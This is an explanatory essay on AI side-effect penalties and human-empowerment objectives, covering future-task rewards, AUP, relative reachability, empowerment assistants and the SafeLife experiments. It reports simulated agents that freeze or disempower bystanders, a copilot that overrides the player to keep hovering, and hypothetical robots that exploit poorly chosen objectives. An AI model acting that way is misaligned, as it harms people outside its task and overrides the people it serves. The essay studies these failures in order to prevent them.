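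$H$ is uncertainty in bits, and $p(\vec a)$ is a probability distribution over action sequences. The bracketed term is how much knowing her actions would reduce an observer's uncertainty about the outcome. Suppose she has two buttons. If each reliably opens a different door, her empowerment is 1 bit. If both open the same door, it is 0. If each opens the wrong door a quarter of the time, her empowerment is only about 0.19 bits, although she can still open the door she wants three times out of four.

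Empowerment in a deterministic world depends only on the number of reachable states, so it may not reflect the damage when an agent replaces the sushi on the conveyor belt with a vase. Suppose there are twenty equally likely goals in this example, each two steps away if the agent can reach it. Twelve need neither object, four need the vase, and four need the sushi, which a customer will eat unless the agent removes it from the belt.

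| | Goals within reach | Empowerment | Future-task ability with a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| leaves both alone | 12 + 4 with the vase | 4 bits | 0.648 |
| swaps them | 12 + 4 with the sushi | 4 bits | 0.486 |

The basic future-task reward gives both situations an ability of 0.648, so only the version with a baseline detects the broken vase. A measure of *human* empowerment has the same weakness, because an assistant could replace four things a person can do with four others without changing her measured empowerment.

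### Helping without guessing the goal

When an assistant is helping a person, this indifference to goals can be an advantage. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) adds a multiple of the person's empowerment to the assistant's ordinary reward. In its gridworld, heavy blocks trap a simulated person, and the assistant can move the blocks but cannot see where the person wants to go. The paper compares this assistant with others that infer the goal from the person's movements. The results below are for a person trapped in the centre of the grid, over 100 trials.

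| Assistant | Person reaches the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| infers the goal from every square | 50% | 2.27 |
| increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference fails when the assistant puts a block on the square the person wants to reach. The person then waits beside the block, so the assistant has no further movement to learn from. An assistant that increases the person's empowerment clears the way in several directions, which takes longer but doesn't depend on guessing the goal correctly.

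Du and colleagues also ran a study with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program could change the player's inputs but could not see the flags. Exact empowerment took too long to compute, so the researchers simulated ten random continuations from each state and used the variance of the lander's final positions. Players landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with this copilot and 17 per cent with one trained without the empowerment term. Players found the game easier with the empowerment copilot. They also reported feeling more in control, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions.

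The variance measure worked less well in larger problems. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with *effective empowerment*, the influence of a person's actions under the policy that person actually follows. The assistant learns to predict future states both with and without knowing the person's latest action. Its reward is the gap between the two predictions, which measures how much the action mattered.

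The assistant played the cooking game Overcooked with a program trained to imitate human players. The new method scored 91.3 in a cramped kitchen, compared with 69.3 for an assistant that moved at random and 5.1 for the earlier method. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the scores were 8.4, 6.0 and 5.7, respectively. An assistant that inferred the player's reward scored lower than the new method in every layout. None of these tests involved real people.

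Myers and colleagues also prove that a person's average reward over many possible goals is at least proportional to the square root of their effective empowerment. The proof assumes that the person can reach every state, chooses better actions more often than worse ones, looks far ahead and has goals spread uniformly over all the states. The last assumption resembles the uniform $F$ of the future-task reward. Because the guarantee is for an average over goals, we can infer little from it about the one goal a particular person has.

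### Empowering one person at another's expense

These assistants help one person and treat everybody else as part of the environment. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measured what happens to a bystander. They generated 400 small grids in which boxes can block both a user and a bystander, and trained the assistant to help only the user. They say the assistant *disempowers* the bystander if the bystander has less effective empowerment with it than with an assistant that acts at random. Each row of the table shows how often this happened in 100 grids.

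| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| move any box | 31% | 58% |
| move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

When the assistant could only push, it sometimes moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. An assistant that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when the bystander moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise. The empowerment calculation already assumes that the bystander moves at random, which may explain why the empowerment assistant had less reason to freeze anyone. More capable assistants were therefore not always worse for bystanders, and the choice of objective mattered most for the most capable assistants.

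Using a random assistant as the baseline affects what counts as harm. In one grid, the bystander starts trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moves the box because the user doesn't need to go there. A random assistant would sometimes move the box by accident, so Yang and colleagues count leaving it in place as disempowerment. It would not count as disempowerment if the baseline were an assistant that does nothing.

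Their measure can still detect losses that reachability misses. Suppose the robot keeps the key to the tool cupboard and hands the carpenter a hammer at noon every day, whatever she does. The state in which she holds a hammer is still reachable, but her actions no longer affect whether she reaches it.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The original assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 grids. The new assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 grids and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The method also requires knowing what every bystander can do, and it weights both people equally for lack of a better rule.

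The experiments do not show how language-model assistants affect bystanders. Yang and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, but only as an example. They also cite a 2025 paper by Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner that estimates the empowerment of language-model agents. Empowerment here measures the agent's own power, so it would not show whether the manager's colleagues can still find a room.

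### A rule for dividing power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a rule for such conflicts. For each person $h$, they add up the chances of achieving every possible goal $g$, after raising each chance to a power $\zeta$ greater than 1:

$$X_h(s) = \sum_g V_h(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

A person's power in bits is $\log_2 X_h$. With $\zeta = 2$, a choice between two certain outcomes gives $X_h = 2$, or 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses with four different outcomes gives $4 \times (1/2)^2 = 1$, or 0 bits. The exponent therefore rewards the robot for making people's choices reliable.

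Heitzig and Potham also account for what people can expect from the robot. In their model, a person plans as though the robot will take the worst action it has not ruled out. If the robot holds the key to the cupboard, the carpenter cannot count on getting a saw and may plan her work without one. Her power rises if the robot commits to unlocking the cupboard whenever she asks. What she can do through the robot counts as her own ability, provided she can rely on it.

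To combine different people's power, the robot minimises a sum of the terms $X_h^{-\xi}$, with $\xi$ at least 1. (A further exponent discourages large swings in total power over time.) Suppose one cook has eight certain options and another has two. By moving a knife, the robot could give the first cook sixteen and leave the second with one. An equal-weight sum of their power would be indifferent, since $3 + 1$ bits becomes $4 + 0$. With $\xi = 1$, the robot compares:

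- leaves the knife: $1/8 + 1/2 = 0.625$
- moves the knife: $1/16 + 1 \approx 1.06$

The lower number is better, so the robot leaves the knife where it is. It would do this no matter how many options the first cook could gain, because the second cook's term alone would be 1. This protects people who have little power, but the designer has to choose the exponent, which determines how much the better-off cook may lose for the other's benefit.

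*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) has a similar structure. It first combines each person's chances of achieving their various goals, then combines the results across people at each moment, and finally across moments and possible futures. Because it combines each person's chances first, the objective can give more weight to the loss of an option when that person has few others.

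### Options a person would rather not have

People often want to make choices that reduce their future options. In the Lunar Lander study, Du and colleagues found that a copilot with too much weight on empowerment overrode the player and hovered, because a lander in the air can still go almost anywhere and a successful landing ends every other possibility. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family who decide to have a child, which will leave them fewer choices of holiday. An assistant should not obstruct that decision.

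She may also prefer not to have an option at all, like a dieter who avoids restaurants that serve cake. Heitzig and Potham's measure increases with the chance of achieving any goal, so easier access to cake always counts as a gain in power. Lowering the weight on empowerment makes the assistant less insistent, but it also weakens the protection for options she does want.

A reward based on the person's expected return can handle these cases, because landing the spacecraft or avoiding the cake raises her return if that is what she wants. But the assistant then has to know what she wants, which is the difficulty empowerment was meant to avoid. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. In one case, a goal-inferring assistant had put a block on the person's goal, and the person stood waiting beside it. If the assistant had switched to empowerment, it would have moved the block away.

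## How the choice of future tasks decides what is protected

An assistant that increases a person's empowerment doesn't have to guess her goal, but its behaviour still depends on what counts as one option. In the future-task reward, the future-task distribution $F$ determines this. Krakovna and colleagues gave every state the same weight, which is itself a judgement about what matters, even though the designer doesn't have to say which states matter. The effect of equal weights depends on how the designer has divided the world into states.

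### A vase and a dial

Suppose a room contains a vase, which is either whole or broken, and a heating dial with 100 settings. If we ignore the robot's position, the room has 2 × 100 = 200 states, each a possible goal with a weight of 1/200. We also ignore discounting to keep the arithmetic simple, so a goal counts fully if the robot can still reach it and not at all otherwise. At first the robot can reach all 200 states.

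- If it breaks the vase, it can still reach the 100 states with a broken vase, so it loses 50 per cent of its ability.
- If it jams the dial, it can reach only two states, one with a whole vase and one with a broken vase, so it loses 99 per cent.

The loss from an accident is the total weight of the goals it rules out. If all goals have equal weight, the loss is the number of states the accident makes unreachable. A robot that had to break either the vase or the dial would therefore break the vase, because that would rule out fewer states, even if the vase were an heirloom and the dial only controlled the heating in an empty cellar.

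The designer can change the count without changing the room. For example, she could distinguish nine patterns in which the pieces of a broken vase might lie on the floor. Nobody cares about the pattern, and the robot can push the pieces from any pattern into any other. Or she could distinguish nine places on the shelf where a whole vase might stand.

| How the designer describes the vase | States in total | States left after breaking it | Loss |
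|---|---|---|---|
| whole, or broken | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| whole, or broken in one of nine patterns | 1,000 | 900 | 10% |
| whole in one of nine places, or broken | 1,000 | 100 | 90% |

In all three cases, jamming the dial makes 99 per cent of future tasks, by weight, unachievable. Breaking the vase rules out between 10 and 90 per cent, although people want the vase just as much in every row. These differences can change what the robot does. In the earlier example with a short path through the vase and a longer one around it, a robot with $\beta = 1$ goes around only if goals that need a whole vase have at least 19 per cent of the weight. With nine patterns of broken pieces, it would take the short path.

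The same difficulty affects the *principle of indifference*, a rule in probability theory that assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. If all we know about a book is that its cover is either red or not red, the rule gives red a probability of 1/2. If we list the possibilities as red, blue, green and any other colour, it gives red 1/4. Both lists look neutral, but the two probabilities cannot both be right. We could find the right probability for book covers by counting books, but the weights in $F$ also express how much a task matters, which we could not learn by counting vases.

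### Which differences should count?

On AXRP, Krakovna proposed describing states as coarsely as possible while still capturing every difference that affects what people want. This rule would merge the nine patterns of broken pieces but keep a red vase separate from a green one if somebody preferred one of the colours. It would also leave out the positions of air molecules, which the podcast's host, Daniel Filan, raised as an example. If reaching a goal meant putting every molecule back in its place, the robot could hardly reach any goal even with the vase whole, so it would lose almost nothing by breaking it.

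Krakovna hoped that an agent trained on household tasks would learn suitable features by itself, such as the objects in the room and their colours, but she had not tried this. Lindner and colleagues point out that an advanced system may do better if it can change its own features to improve its predictions. The designer would then no longer control how finely the system divides the world, and the weights in $F$ could change without anyone deciding to change them.

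To use the coarse description, the designer has to know which differences people care about. Krakovna accepted this on AXRP and, following the researcher Rohin Shah, said that a measure of impact probably cannot be both useful and independent of human values. She gave Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but it may matter a great deal if the water is special.

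Even a good description of the features doesn't determine how much weight each should get. Suppose a house has ten features that people care about, each either in order or ruined, which gives 1,024 states. Permanently ruining any one feature halves the number of states the robot can reach, so a cracked mug carries the same penalty as a burst gas pipe. Krakovna thought the right features might make separate weights unnecessary, though she wasn't sure. This example suggests they would still be needed.

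Lindner and colleagues describe a similar failure in a chemical plant. The agent is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It therefore prefers a reaction that releases a little toxic waste to one that releases a larger mass of harmless waste, such as oxygen. Raising the penalty never makes the agent prefer the harmless reaction, and a large enough penalty makes it shut down the plant.

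A further problem with the ten features is that each loss reduces the robot's ability by less than the one before. The first removes 50 per cent of the original ability, the second 25 per cent and the tenth only about 0.1 per cent. A robot whose task requires several irreversible changes therefore has less and less reason to protect everything else. This is a milder form of the fault that made the reversibility reward useless once the robot had broken an egg.

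The designer can avoid it with goals that concern one feature each, such as "the mug is whole", which covers every state with a whole mug. If ten such goals have equal weight, each loss removes 10 per cent of the total weight, whatever the order. But single-feature goals leave out tasks that need several things at once, like serving a fried and a boiled egg at the same breakfast. A designer who wants to protect both kinds of task has to include both kinds of goal and decide how much weight each gets.

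### Eggs that somebody might need later

If $\beta$ is too high, the robot never uses its eggs, as one reviewer feared. A lower $\beta$ solves this, but the same $\beta$ also applies to everything else in the kitchen. The designer can be more precise by changing $F$.

Suppose there are twelve eggs and the state records only how many are left, from 0 to 12. With equal weights, using one egg rules out one of the thirteen states and reduces the future-task reward by about 7.7 per cent. Each further egg reduces it by the same amount, so the robot has as strong an incentive to leave a full box unopened as to save the last egg.

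Now suppose that $F$ contains dishes instead. Half of the later tasks need one egg, 30 per cent need three and 20 per cent need four. Using eggs then costs:

- nothing, as long as four or more are left afterwards
- 20 per cent, when the number falls from four to three
- 30 per cent, when it falls from three to two
- nothing, when it falls from two to one
- 50 per cent, when the robot uses the last one

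This is much closer to how a cook behaves. If the robot can buy more eggs in three steps, it loses even less by using the last egg, because at $\gamma = 0.9$ it keeps about 73 per cent of the value of each egg dish.

However, weighting by dishes creates a new gap, because the proposal considers only one later task and no dish on the list needs more than four eggs. The robot could smash eight of the twelve without penalty. To protect the whole box, the designer would have to include longer tasks, such as cooking breakfast every day for a week. She would then need to know how many eggs people will use that week as well as what they might ask for next.

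### A museum full of statues

Another reviewer of the paper by Krakovna and colleagues imagined a robot in a museum. The future-task reward would seem to need a separate task for every statue, whereas a reward for reversibility covers them all, including any the designer has overlooked. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in their reply, published by NeurIPS, that a uniform $F$ includes the initial state among its goals.

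This is correct but gives the statues little protection by itself. If the museum has 100 statues, each whole or broken, it has $2^{100}$ states, and the initial state has a weight of less than $10^{-30}$. A better reply is that any given statue is whole in half of all the states, so breaking it makes half of them unreachable. The designer doesn't have to list any tasks. Random samples also work well. If the agent draws ten states at random, the probability that a particular statue is broken in all of them is $1/2^{10}$, or about 0.1 per cent. The average goal in this sample is a museum with fifty broken statues. No curator would request that, but the agent can reach it only if the other fifty are still whole.

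The protection doesn't last if the robot starts breaking statues. After it has broken four, it can reach fewer than one of its ten sampled goals on average, so it has little reason to spare the other 96. The state must also record the statues' condition. If it records only the robot's position, the robot loses no reward by knocking them over, and a reward for reversibility wouldn't protect them either.

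The designer could combine the two approaches by reserving, say, 10 per cent of the weight for the initial state. The robot would then lose at least that 10 per cent for any permanent change that the state records, even one nobody had thought of. This suits the museum, where the robot can do its job without changing anything permanently. It suits a kitchen less well, because the robot would lose the whole reserve as soon as it broke an egg.

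### Harmful tasks

A uniform $F$ also includes goals that nobody should pursue. Suppose a laboratory freezer contains the last sample of a dangerous pathogen, and $F$ gives a weight of one third each to keeping the sample in the freezer, destroying it and releasing it. A robot that destroys the sample can no longer store or release it, so it loses two thirds of its ability to achieve future tasks. Releasing the pathogen counts as an equal loss, because the robot can then no longer store or destroy it. If the state includes the people who would fall ill, releasing the pathogen counts as a larger loss, but destroying it still counts as a loss.

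Most harmful tasks don't change a robot's behaviour when they are included in $F$. A robot that keeps a vase whole can still smash it later, so including "smash the vase" makes no difference to how it treats a whole vase. Harmful tasks do change the robot's behaviour when removing a danger is irreversible, as with destroying a pathogen, dismantling a weapon or deleting stolen data.

If people explicitly ask the robot to destroy the sample, the reward for that task can outweigh the loss, as it does when the robot breaks eggs for an omelette. Abilities that look harmful may also be worth preserving, because the designer may be wrong about what is harmful. In a gridworld test by Turner and colleagues, an agent with the AUP penalty stayed able to pursue a reward and, almost as well, its exact opposite. They argue that this gives the designer more room for error in the first objective. This argument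 is convincing if only people who want to correct mistakes can give the robot new instructions, but the same ability would be just as useful to a thief who got hold of the robot.

The designer could instead give "released" a weight of 0. If the other two conditions have equal weight, the robot loses half of its ability by destroying the sample and all of it by releasing the sample. For the robot to lose nothing by destroying the sample, she would also have to give "in the freezer" a weight of 0, although a vaccine researcher might need the sample. She has to make that choice herself, because it can't be settled by a rule about counting states.

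A negative weight for "released" would go too far, because the robot would gain reward by making the release impossible. It would then have a reason to destroy the sample without being asked. A reference agent that does nothing would not remove this incentive, because the robot does best when the value of the harmful task falls to 0. With enough harmful tasks on the list, the robot would also have a reason to confiscate ordinary objects that can be used for harm, such as kitchen knives.

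### Harm that leaves every option open

Suppose a nursing robot can change a dressing gently in six steps or roughly in four. The rough method hurts, but both methods leave the patient and the room in the same condition, and neither affects the robot's ability along the way. Writing $A$ for that ability, the totals at $\gamma = 0.9$ are:

- rough: $0.656 + \beta A$
- gentle: $0.531 + \beta A$

The robot chooses the rough method at every $\beta$. No choice of $F$ can change this, because $F$ affects only the value of $A$, which is the same on both sides.

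The designer might try to fix the problem by including the patient's memory in the state. Rough treatment would then make the goal "the patient has no memory of being hurt" impossible. But harmless conversations leave memories too, so the designer would need to give memories of pain special weight. The robot could also make the goal achievable again by giving the patient a drug that erased the memory, which would do nothing about the pain itself.

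The same remedy works better for privacy than for pain, because a breach of privacy continues, whereas pain is bad while it happens. If a robot shows a diary to a visitor and puts it back on the shelf, every object in the room is where it was, but the visitor still knows what the diary says. If the state included who knows the diary's contents, this would count as a lasting loss.

In the *Damage* level used by Turner and colleagues, AUP agents avoided bumping into a person. Contact removes the person from the grid, so the level tests whether the agent avoids making somebody disappear, not whether it avoids hurting somebody who then carries on as before. To prevent the second kind of harm, the designer has to put a penalty in the task reward or impose a separate constraint.

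### Rules for choosing $F$

The table compares six ways to choose the weights.

| Rule | What the designer has to supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| equal weight for every state | a description of the states | a finer description changes the weights |
| random reward functions | a description of the states and a range of rewards | many losses hardly register |
| tasks seen before | a record of past tasks | new or rare tasks get no weight |
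| tasks learned from feedback | people's judgements in varied situations | errors in unfamiliar situations |
| weights for importance | a common scale of importance | a guess about one rare task can dominate |
| worst case | a list of the possibilities to guard against | one extreme entry can block useful action |

Equal weights also take a lot of computation. As Turner and colleagues point out, relative reachability needs the distance between every pair of states. The room with the vase and the dial has 40,000 pairs, and the version with nine patterns of broken pieces has a million. Sampling reduces the work but can change $F$. The network agents in the 2020 experiments drew their goals from states they had already encountered. If such an agent breaks the vase early in most of its practice runs, most of its stored states will have a broken vase. If 90 out of 100 do, breaking the vase makes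 only 10 per cent of the stored goals unreachable. The agent's early carelessness therefore reduces the penalty for breaking the vase later.

AUP uses random reward functions by default. The reasoning is that abilities tend to rise and fall together. As evidence, Turner and colleagues report that five random functions were enough to prevent the side effect in one of their gridworlds.

The vase and the dial show when this reasoning is weak. If each state has an independent, uniform random reward between 0 and 1, and the robot eventually settles in the best of the $n$ states it can reach, the reward there is $n/(n+1)$ on average.

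| | States within reach | Average best reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing damaged | 200 | 0.995 | |
| vase broken | 100 | 0.990 | 0.5% |
| dial jammed | 2 | 0.667 | 33% |

Breaking the vase halves the number of reachable states but lowers the average value of the best reachable state by only 0.5 per cent, because the best of 100 random states is almost as good as the best of 200. A small sample of functions will usually still reveal the damage. The best state needs a whole vase for half of the functions, so the probability that five random functions all show no loss is only 1/32. But the average loss is so small that the penalty needs a large weight to outweigh even a modest shortcut.

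Tasks the agent has seen before are more informative. Turner and colleagues suggest training an agent first to handle vases, then to clean, and then to make widgets with factory equipment. When the agent later gets a more ambitious task, its AUP penalty uses what it learned about the earlier ones, so it avoids damaging vases, making a mess or interfering with the equipment. Nobody has to list the ways each of these can go wrong. However, a fire extinguisher that nobody has ever used gets no protection. An agent that was never trained to play music also has no reason to spare a piano, unless damaging it would interfere with a task the agent knows.

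**Feedback from people** could fill such gaps, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest it as future work. The designer might ask people to compare accidents. If they would rather have a jammed dial than a broken vase, goals that need an intact vase must have more total weight than goals that need a different dial setting. Each answer gives one such inequality, and many distributions may satisfy them all. If an object never appears in a comparison, its weight depends on the learning method's assumptions. Answers about harms that close no option would also distort the learned weights. If people reject the rough nursing robot because it causes pain, no $F$ can account for their answer, and the method may give weight to some unrelated option instead.

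Weighting future tasks by importance, as Krakovna suggested on AXRP, can protect things that people seldom need. Suppose half of later tasks are making coffee and one in a thousand is putting out a fire. If putting out a fire is 1,000 times as important as making coffee, the fire extinguisher gets twice the weight of the coffee machine. If it is only ten times as important, the extinguisher gets a fiftieth of the coffee machine's weight. The designer has to choose how important each task is, and Lindner and colleagues warn that specifying values in this way brings back the risk of misspecification that the auxiliary reward was meant to reduce.

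**Worst-case rules** avoid relying on a single set of weights. The simplest version scores each state by the task the agent could do least well from there. This fails in the kitchen because breaking one egg may make some task impossible and reduce the score to 0, and a fire then can't lower it further. A better version uses several candidate distributions and scores each action by the largest loss under any of them. If one candidate puts most of its weight on the vase and another puts most of its weight on the dial, the rule strongly encourages the robot to protect both. But if one candidate gives a high weight to keeping the pathogen, the rule strongly discourages the robot from destroying it, however little weight the others give to that goal. Turner and colleagues doubt that a designer can always specify a reasonable set of candidates.

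Krakovna and colleagues describe a method in which the agent knows it may change some features of the environment and asks its supervisor about others. The designer has to decide less in advance, but she still has to list the features, which adds to her work.

### Why not learn the reward itself?

If the designer can find out which future tasks people care about and how much, she could perhaps learn their full reward function instead, making a separate reward for future tasks unnecessary. Krakovna granted on AXRP that a measure that includes human preferences may be no easier to get right than learning people's values in general, but said she was uncertain.

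One reply is that $F$ requires less knowledge. For the robot cook with one egg, the designer had to know only that half of the customers wanted it fried, not what the next customer wanted. A rough $F$ may also be good enough. In the example with two paths, a robot with $\beta = 1$ goes around the vase whether goals that need the vase have 20 or 90 per cent of the weight. Turner and colleagues expect existing methods to be fairly insensitive to the exact distribution, but call for further theoretical work on this. The example with nine patterns suggests a limit, because a weight of 10 per cent is too low there.

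The agent can also work out many actions to avoid from a single future task. If it knows that people may want to put flowers in the vase, it can use its model of the room to conclude that it should not drop the vase, seal its neck or lock it in a cupboard. An agent that learns only which actions people disapprove of might need an example of each. This advantage disappears if the agent can plan ahead and has learned that people like flowers in the vase, because ordinary planning then protects the vase.

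Krakovna and colleagues give a different reply, that it is unclear how well an agent can learn from human oversight to avoid side effects, since this depends on how varied its training situations are and how well it generalises. They expect an auxiliary reward to be more reliable, and suggest starting with one and then correcting it with human feedback. This is a good argument for a simple $F$ that needs no feedback, but not for an $F$ learned from feedback, which would depend on the same variety and generalisation.

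Krakovna suggested on AXRP that a separate term for side effects would be easier to interpret. A designer reading a list of future tasks may notice that none of them involves the piano, an omission that would be much harder to see in one large learned reward. But she also warned that a measure that seems to work could give designers a false sense of security and lead them to leave out other safeguards.

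The objection is correct that $F$ needs information about human values and that a complete reward function would make $F$ redundant. The objection is less persuasive when the designer has only a rough idea of what people may want, the case the proposal was meant for.

### How patient and how skilled is the later agent?

The designer's choice of $\gamma$, like the choice of $F$, affects what is protected. A future task is worth less the longer the agent expects to take to complete it, and $\gamma$ determines how much less. Suppose the robot can glue a broken vase back together in 20 steps. The table shows how much of the value of a task with the vase remains after the robot breaks the vase.

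| Discount factor | Value that remains |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 82% |
| 0.999 | 98% |
| no discounting | 100% |

With no discounting, the penalty applies only to permanent damage, as Krakovna and colleagues explained in 2018. Whether a 20-step delay matters depends on the later task. It matters if guests are about to arrive with flowers, but not if the vase will stay in the attic until spring.

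A low discount factor also protects distant goals less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a goal 2 steps away is worth about eight times as much as one 22 steps away, so the designer would have to give the distant goal about eight times the weight to protect it equally. A low discount factor may also discourage the agent from moving at all. Turner and colleagues found that low discount factors penalised movement heavily, because each step changes the distance to whatever is nearby.

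The assumption about skill has a similar effect, because the formula uses the optimal value $V^*$, under which the vase counts as repairable if *any* sequence of actions would repair it. If the agent that gets the later task isn't skilled enough to do the repair, the vase stays broken, but the formula accounts only for a delay.

Optimal values also don't include the time an agent needs to find missing information. Suppose the only record of a safe's four-digit combination is a slip of paper, and the robot shreds it. The best policy for opening the safe is still to enter the right four digits, so $V^*$ doesn't fall. But an agent that doesn't know the combination may have to try up to 10,000 numbers. If each attempt takes one step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the value of the task falls from 0.99 to about 0.01. To make the robot keep the slip, the designer has to calculate the value for an agent that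 doesn't know the combination.

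## Which future tasks have been tried

A designer could avoid most of the work of choosing $F$ if keeping arbitrary tasks achievable also protected the tasks that matter. Most of the evidence on this comes from attainable utility preservation (AUP), because it was tested with random auxiliary rewards. If an agent that preserves its ability to earn these rewards also leaves crates and people alone, the exact choice of tasks may not matter much.

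### How many random rewards are enough?

The AUP agents in the 2019 gridworlds used 30 random reward functions by default, but Turner and colleagues found that five were enough to keep an agent from wedging a crate in a corner.

Their explanation for this is that an agent's abilities tend to rise and fall together. Otherwise, they argue, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of random functions before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects".

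We can estimate when a few functions should be enough. Suppose an accident makes a fraction $q$ of the states unreachable, and that without the accident, the agent would settle in the best state for whichever function it pursued. If we ignore discounting, a random function detects the accident only if its best state is among those lost, which happens with probability $q$. The probability that none of $n$ random functions detects it is $(1-q)^n$.

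| Share of states lost | One function misses it | Five all miss it | Thirty all miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.001% | almost never |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | almost never |
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 4% |
| 1% | 99% | 95% | 74% |

The number of functions needed depends on the share of states lost, not on the total number of states. A wedged crate rules out every state with the crate anywhere else, probably most of the states in the level, which would explain why five functions detected it. The same five would usually miss an accident that made only a few states unreachable.

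It was still unclear whether random rewards would work in larger worlds. *Attainable Utility Preservation*, a post about the gridworld results and an early version of the next experiment, raises the possibility that serious environments would need exponentially more reward functions. The crate level had many more states than the other gridworlds, and performance there suffered most when there were few functions.

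### The SafeLife experiment

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli studied this question in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* using SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. In the original game, each cell of a grid is alive or dead, and the number of living neighbours determines its state at the next step. SafeLife adds an agent that walks around and can create or destroy adjacent cells. Cells in the eight squares around the agent stop changing, so it can disrupt a moving pattern just by approaching. SafeLife has billions of states, compared with dozens in the gridworlds, and damage can keep spreading after the agent has left.

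The experiment had four tasks:

- *Append-still-easy* rewards the agent for keeping grey cells alive on blue squares.
- *Append-still* is the same task with more green cells in the way.
- *Append-spawn* adds sources that produce yellow cells at random.
- *Prune-still-easy* rewards the agent for removing red cells.

The green cells form fragile patterns that do not affect the task reward. To measure side effects, the researchers compared the green cells at the end of an episode with the arrangement that would have existed without the agent. Their score, which the agent never received, was the Wasserstein distance between the two arrangements, roughly the least movement needed to turn one into the other. A score of 0 means the agent disturbed nothing, and each disturbed pattern adds about 4.

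With so many states, an agent could not learn the values of a reward that assigned a separate random number to each. The researchers therefore built a single auxiliary reward from the agent's own observations:

1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps and stores the screens it sees.
2. A neural network called a variational autoencoder learns to compress each screen into one number from which it can roughly reconstruct the screen.
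3. This number becomes the auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, another network learns to estimate how much of it the agent could earn after each action.
4. The agent trains for 3.9 million steps on the task reward minus the AUP penalty for this one auxiliary reward. The penalty's weight $\lambda$ rises gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

The experiments used four comparison agents. Two learned from the task reward alone, one with PPO and the other with DQN, both standard algorithms. A third used AUP with a cruder auxiliary reward, a randomly weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken image of the screen. The fourth was penalized for every cell that differed from its starting value. Every agent except the DQN one learned with PPO. For each task, the researchers generated four sets of eight levels and trained most kinds of agent 18 times in total. They tested the agents on the same levels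 used for training.

### What the penalty achieved

The table compares AUP with PPO, the algorithm it was built on, and adds the result for the penalty on changed cells.

| Task | AUP's reward | AUP's side effects | Penalty on changed cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | higher than PPO's | 28% of PPO's | few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| prune-still-easy | similar to PPO's | about 75% of PPO's | far fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
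| append-still | lower than PPO's | 63% of PPO's | fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| append-spawn | 111% of PPO's | 39% of PPO's | usually no reward at all |

The penalty on changed cells prevented side effects well in the three tasks where nothing moved by itself, because the agent caused almost every change to the grid. In append-spawn, yellow cells kept appearing whatever the agent did, and the agent wandered erratically. AUP still worked there because it compares each action with doing nothing.

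Part of AUP's advantage in append-spawn may come from its shorter episodes, which left it less time to do damage. Its episodes lasted 67 per cent as long as PPO's, and its side effects *per step* were about 58 per cent of PPO's. But shorter episodes can't explain the improvement in general, because in append-still AUP's episodes were longer, averaging about 780 steps to PPO's 472. There, AUP's side effects were 63 per cent of PPO's in total and about 38 per cent per step.

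The results varied considerably with the levels. In separate runs on append-still-easy with the default settings, AUP caused just over half the side effects that PPO did, compared with 28 per cent in the main experiment. In a post about *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner lists as an open question how often AUP does relatively worse because of the levels that happen to come up. Turner also asks why AUP did much better on append-spawn than on prune-still-easy, which seems easier.

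Reviewers of the submitted version of *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* were impressed that the method worked at this scale. But one regarded the experiments only as a proof of concept. Another pointed out that several of the main results overlapped heavily between agents, and asked what a percentage reduction in the score would mean in a more realistic environment. This is hard to answer because the score counts all green patterns alike, while people would mind some losses far more than others.

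The method also needs 1.1 million steps of practice before any penalty applies. This is harmless in a game, but a robot acting at random in a real kitchen could do a lot of damage before learning to avoid it.

### Why was one reward enough?

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli had expected to need more than one auxiliary reward. They suggest that destroying a pattern lowers the optimal value of many reward functions at once, so the loss will show up in almost any one of them. This is the same explanation as for the five functions in the crate level, but it doesn't explain why the much larger world needed fewer.

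They do prove why one reward can leave an agent free to move around. Suppose the agent can certainly get from state $s$ to state $s'$ in at most $k$ steps, and back again in at most $k$ steps. Then for *every* reward function with values between 0 and 1:

$$\left|V_R^*(s) - V_R^*(s')\right| \le \frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.97$, the value used in SafeLife, the largest possible difference between two states is about 33. If the agent can get back in one step, the difference is at most 1, so a reversible action incurs only a small penalty, whatever the auxiliary reward is. The theorem does not show that an irreversible action incurs a large penalty. The penalty may be 0 if the auxiliary reward is unrelated to what the agent destroyed.

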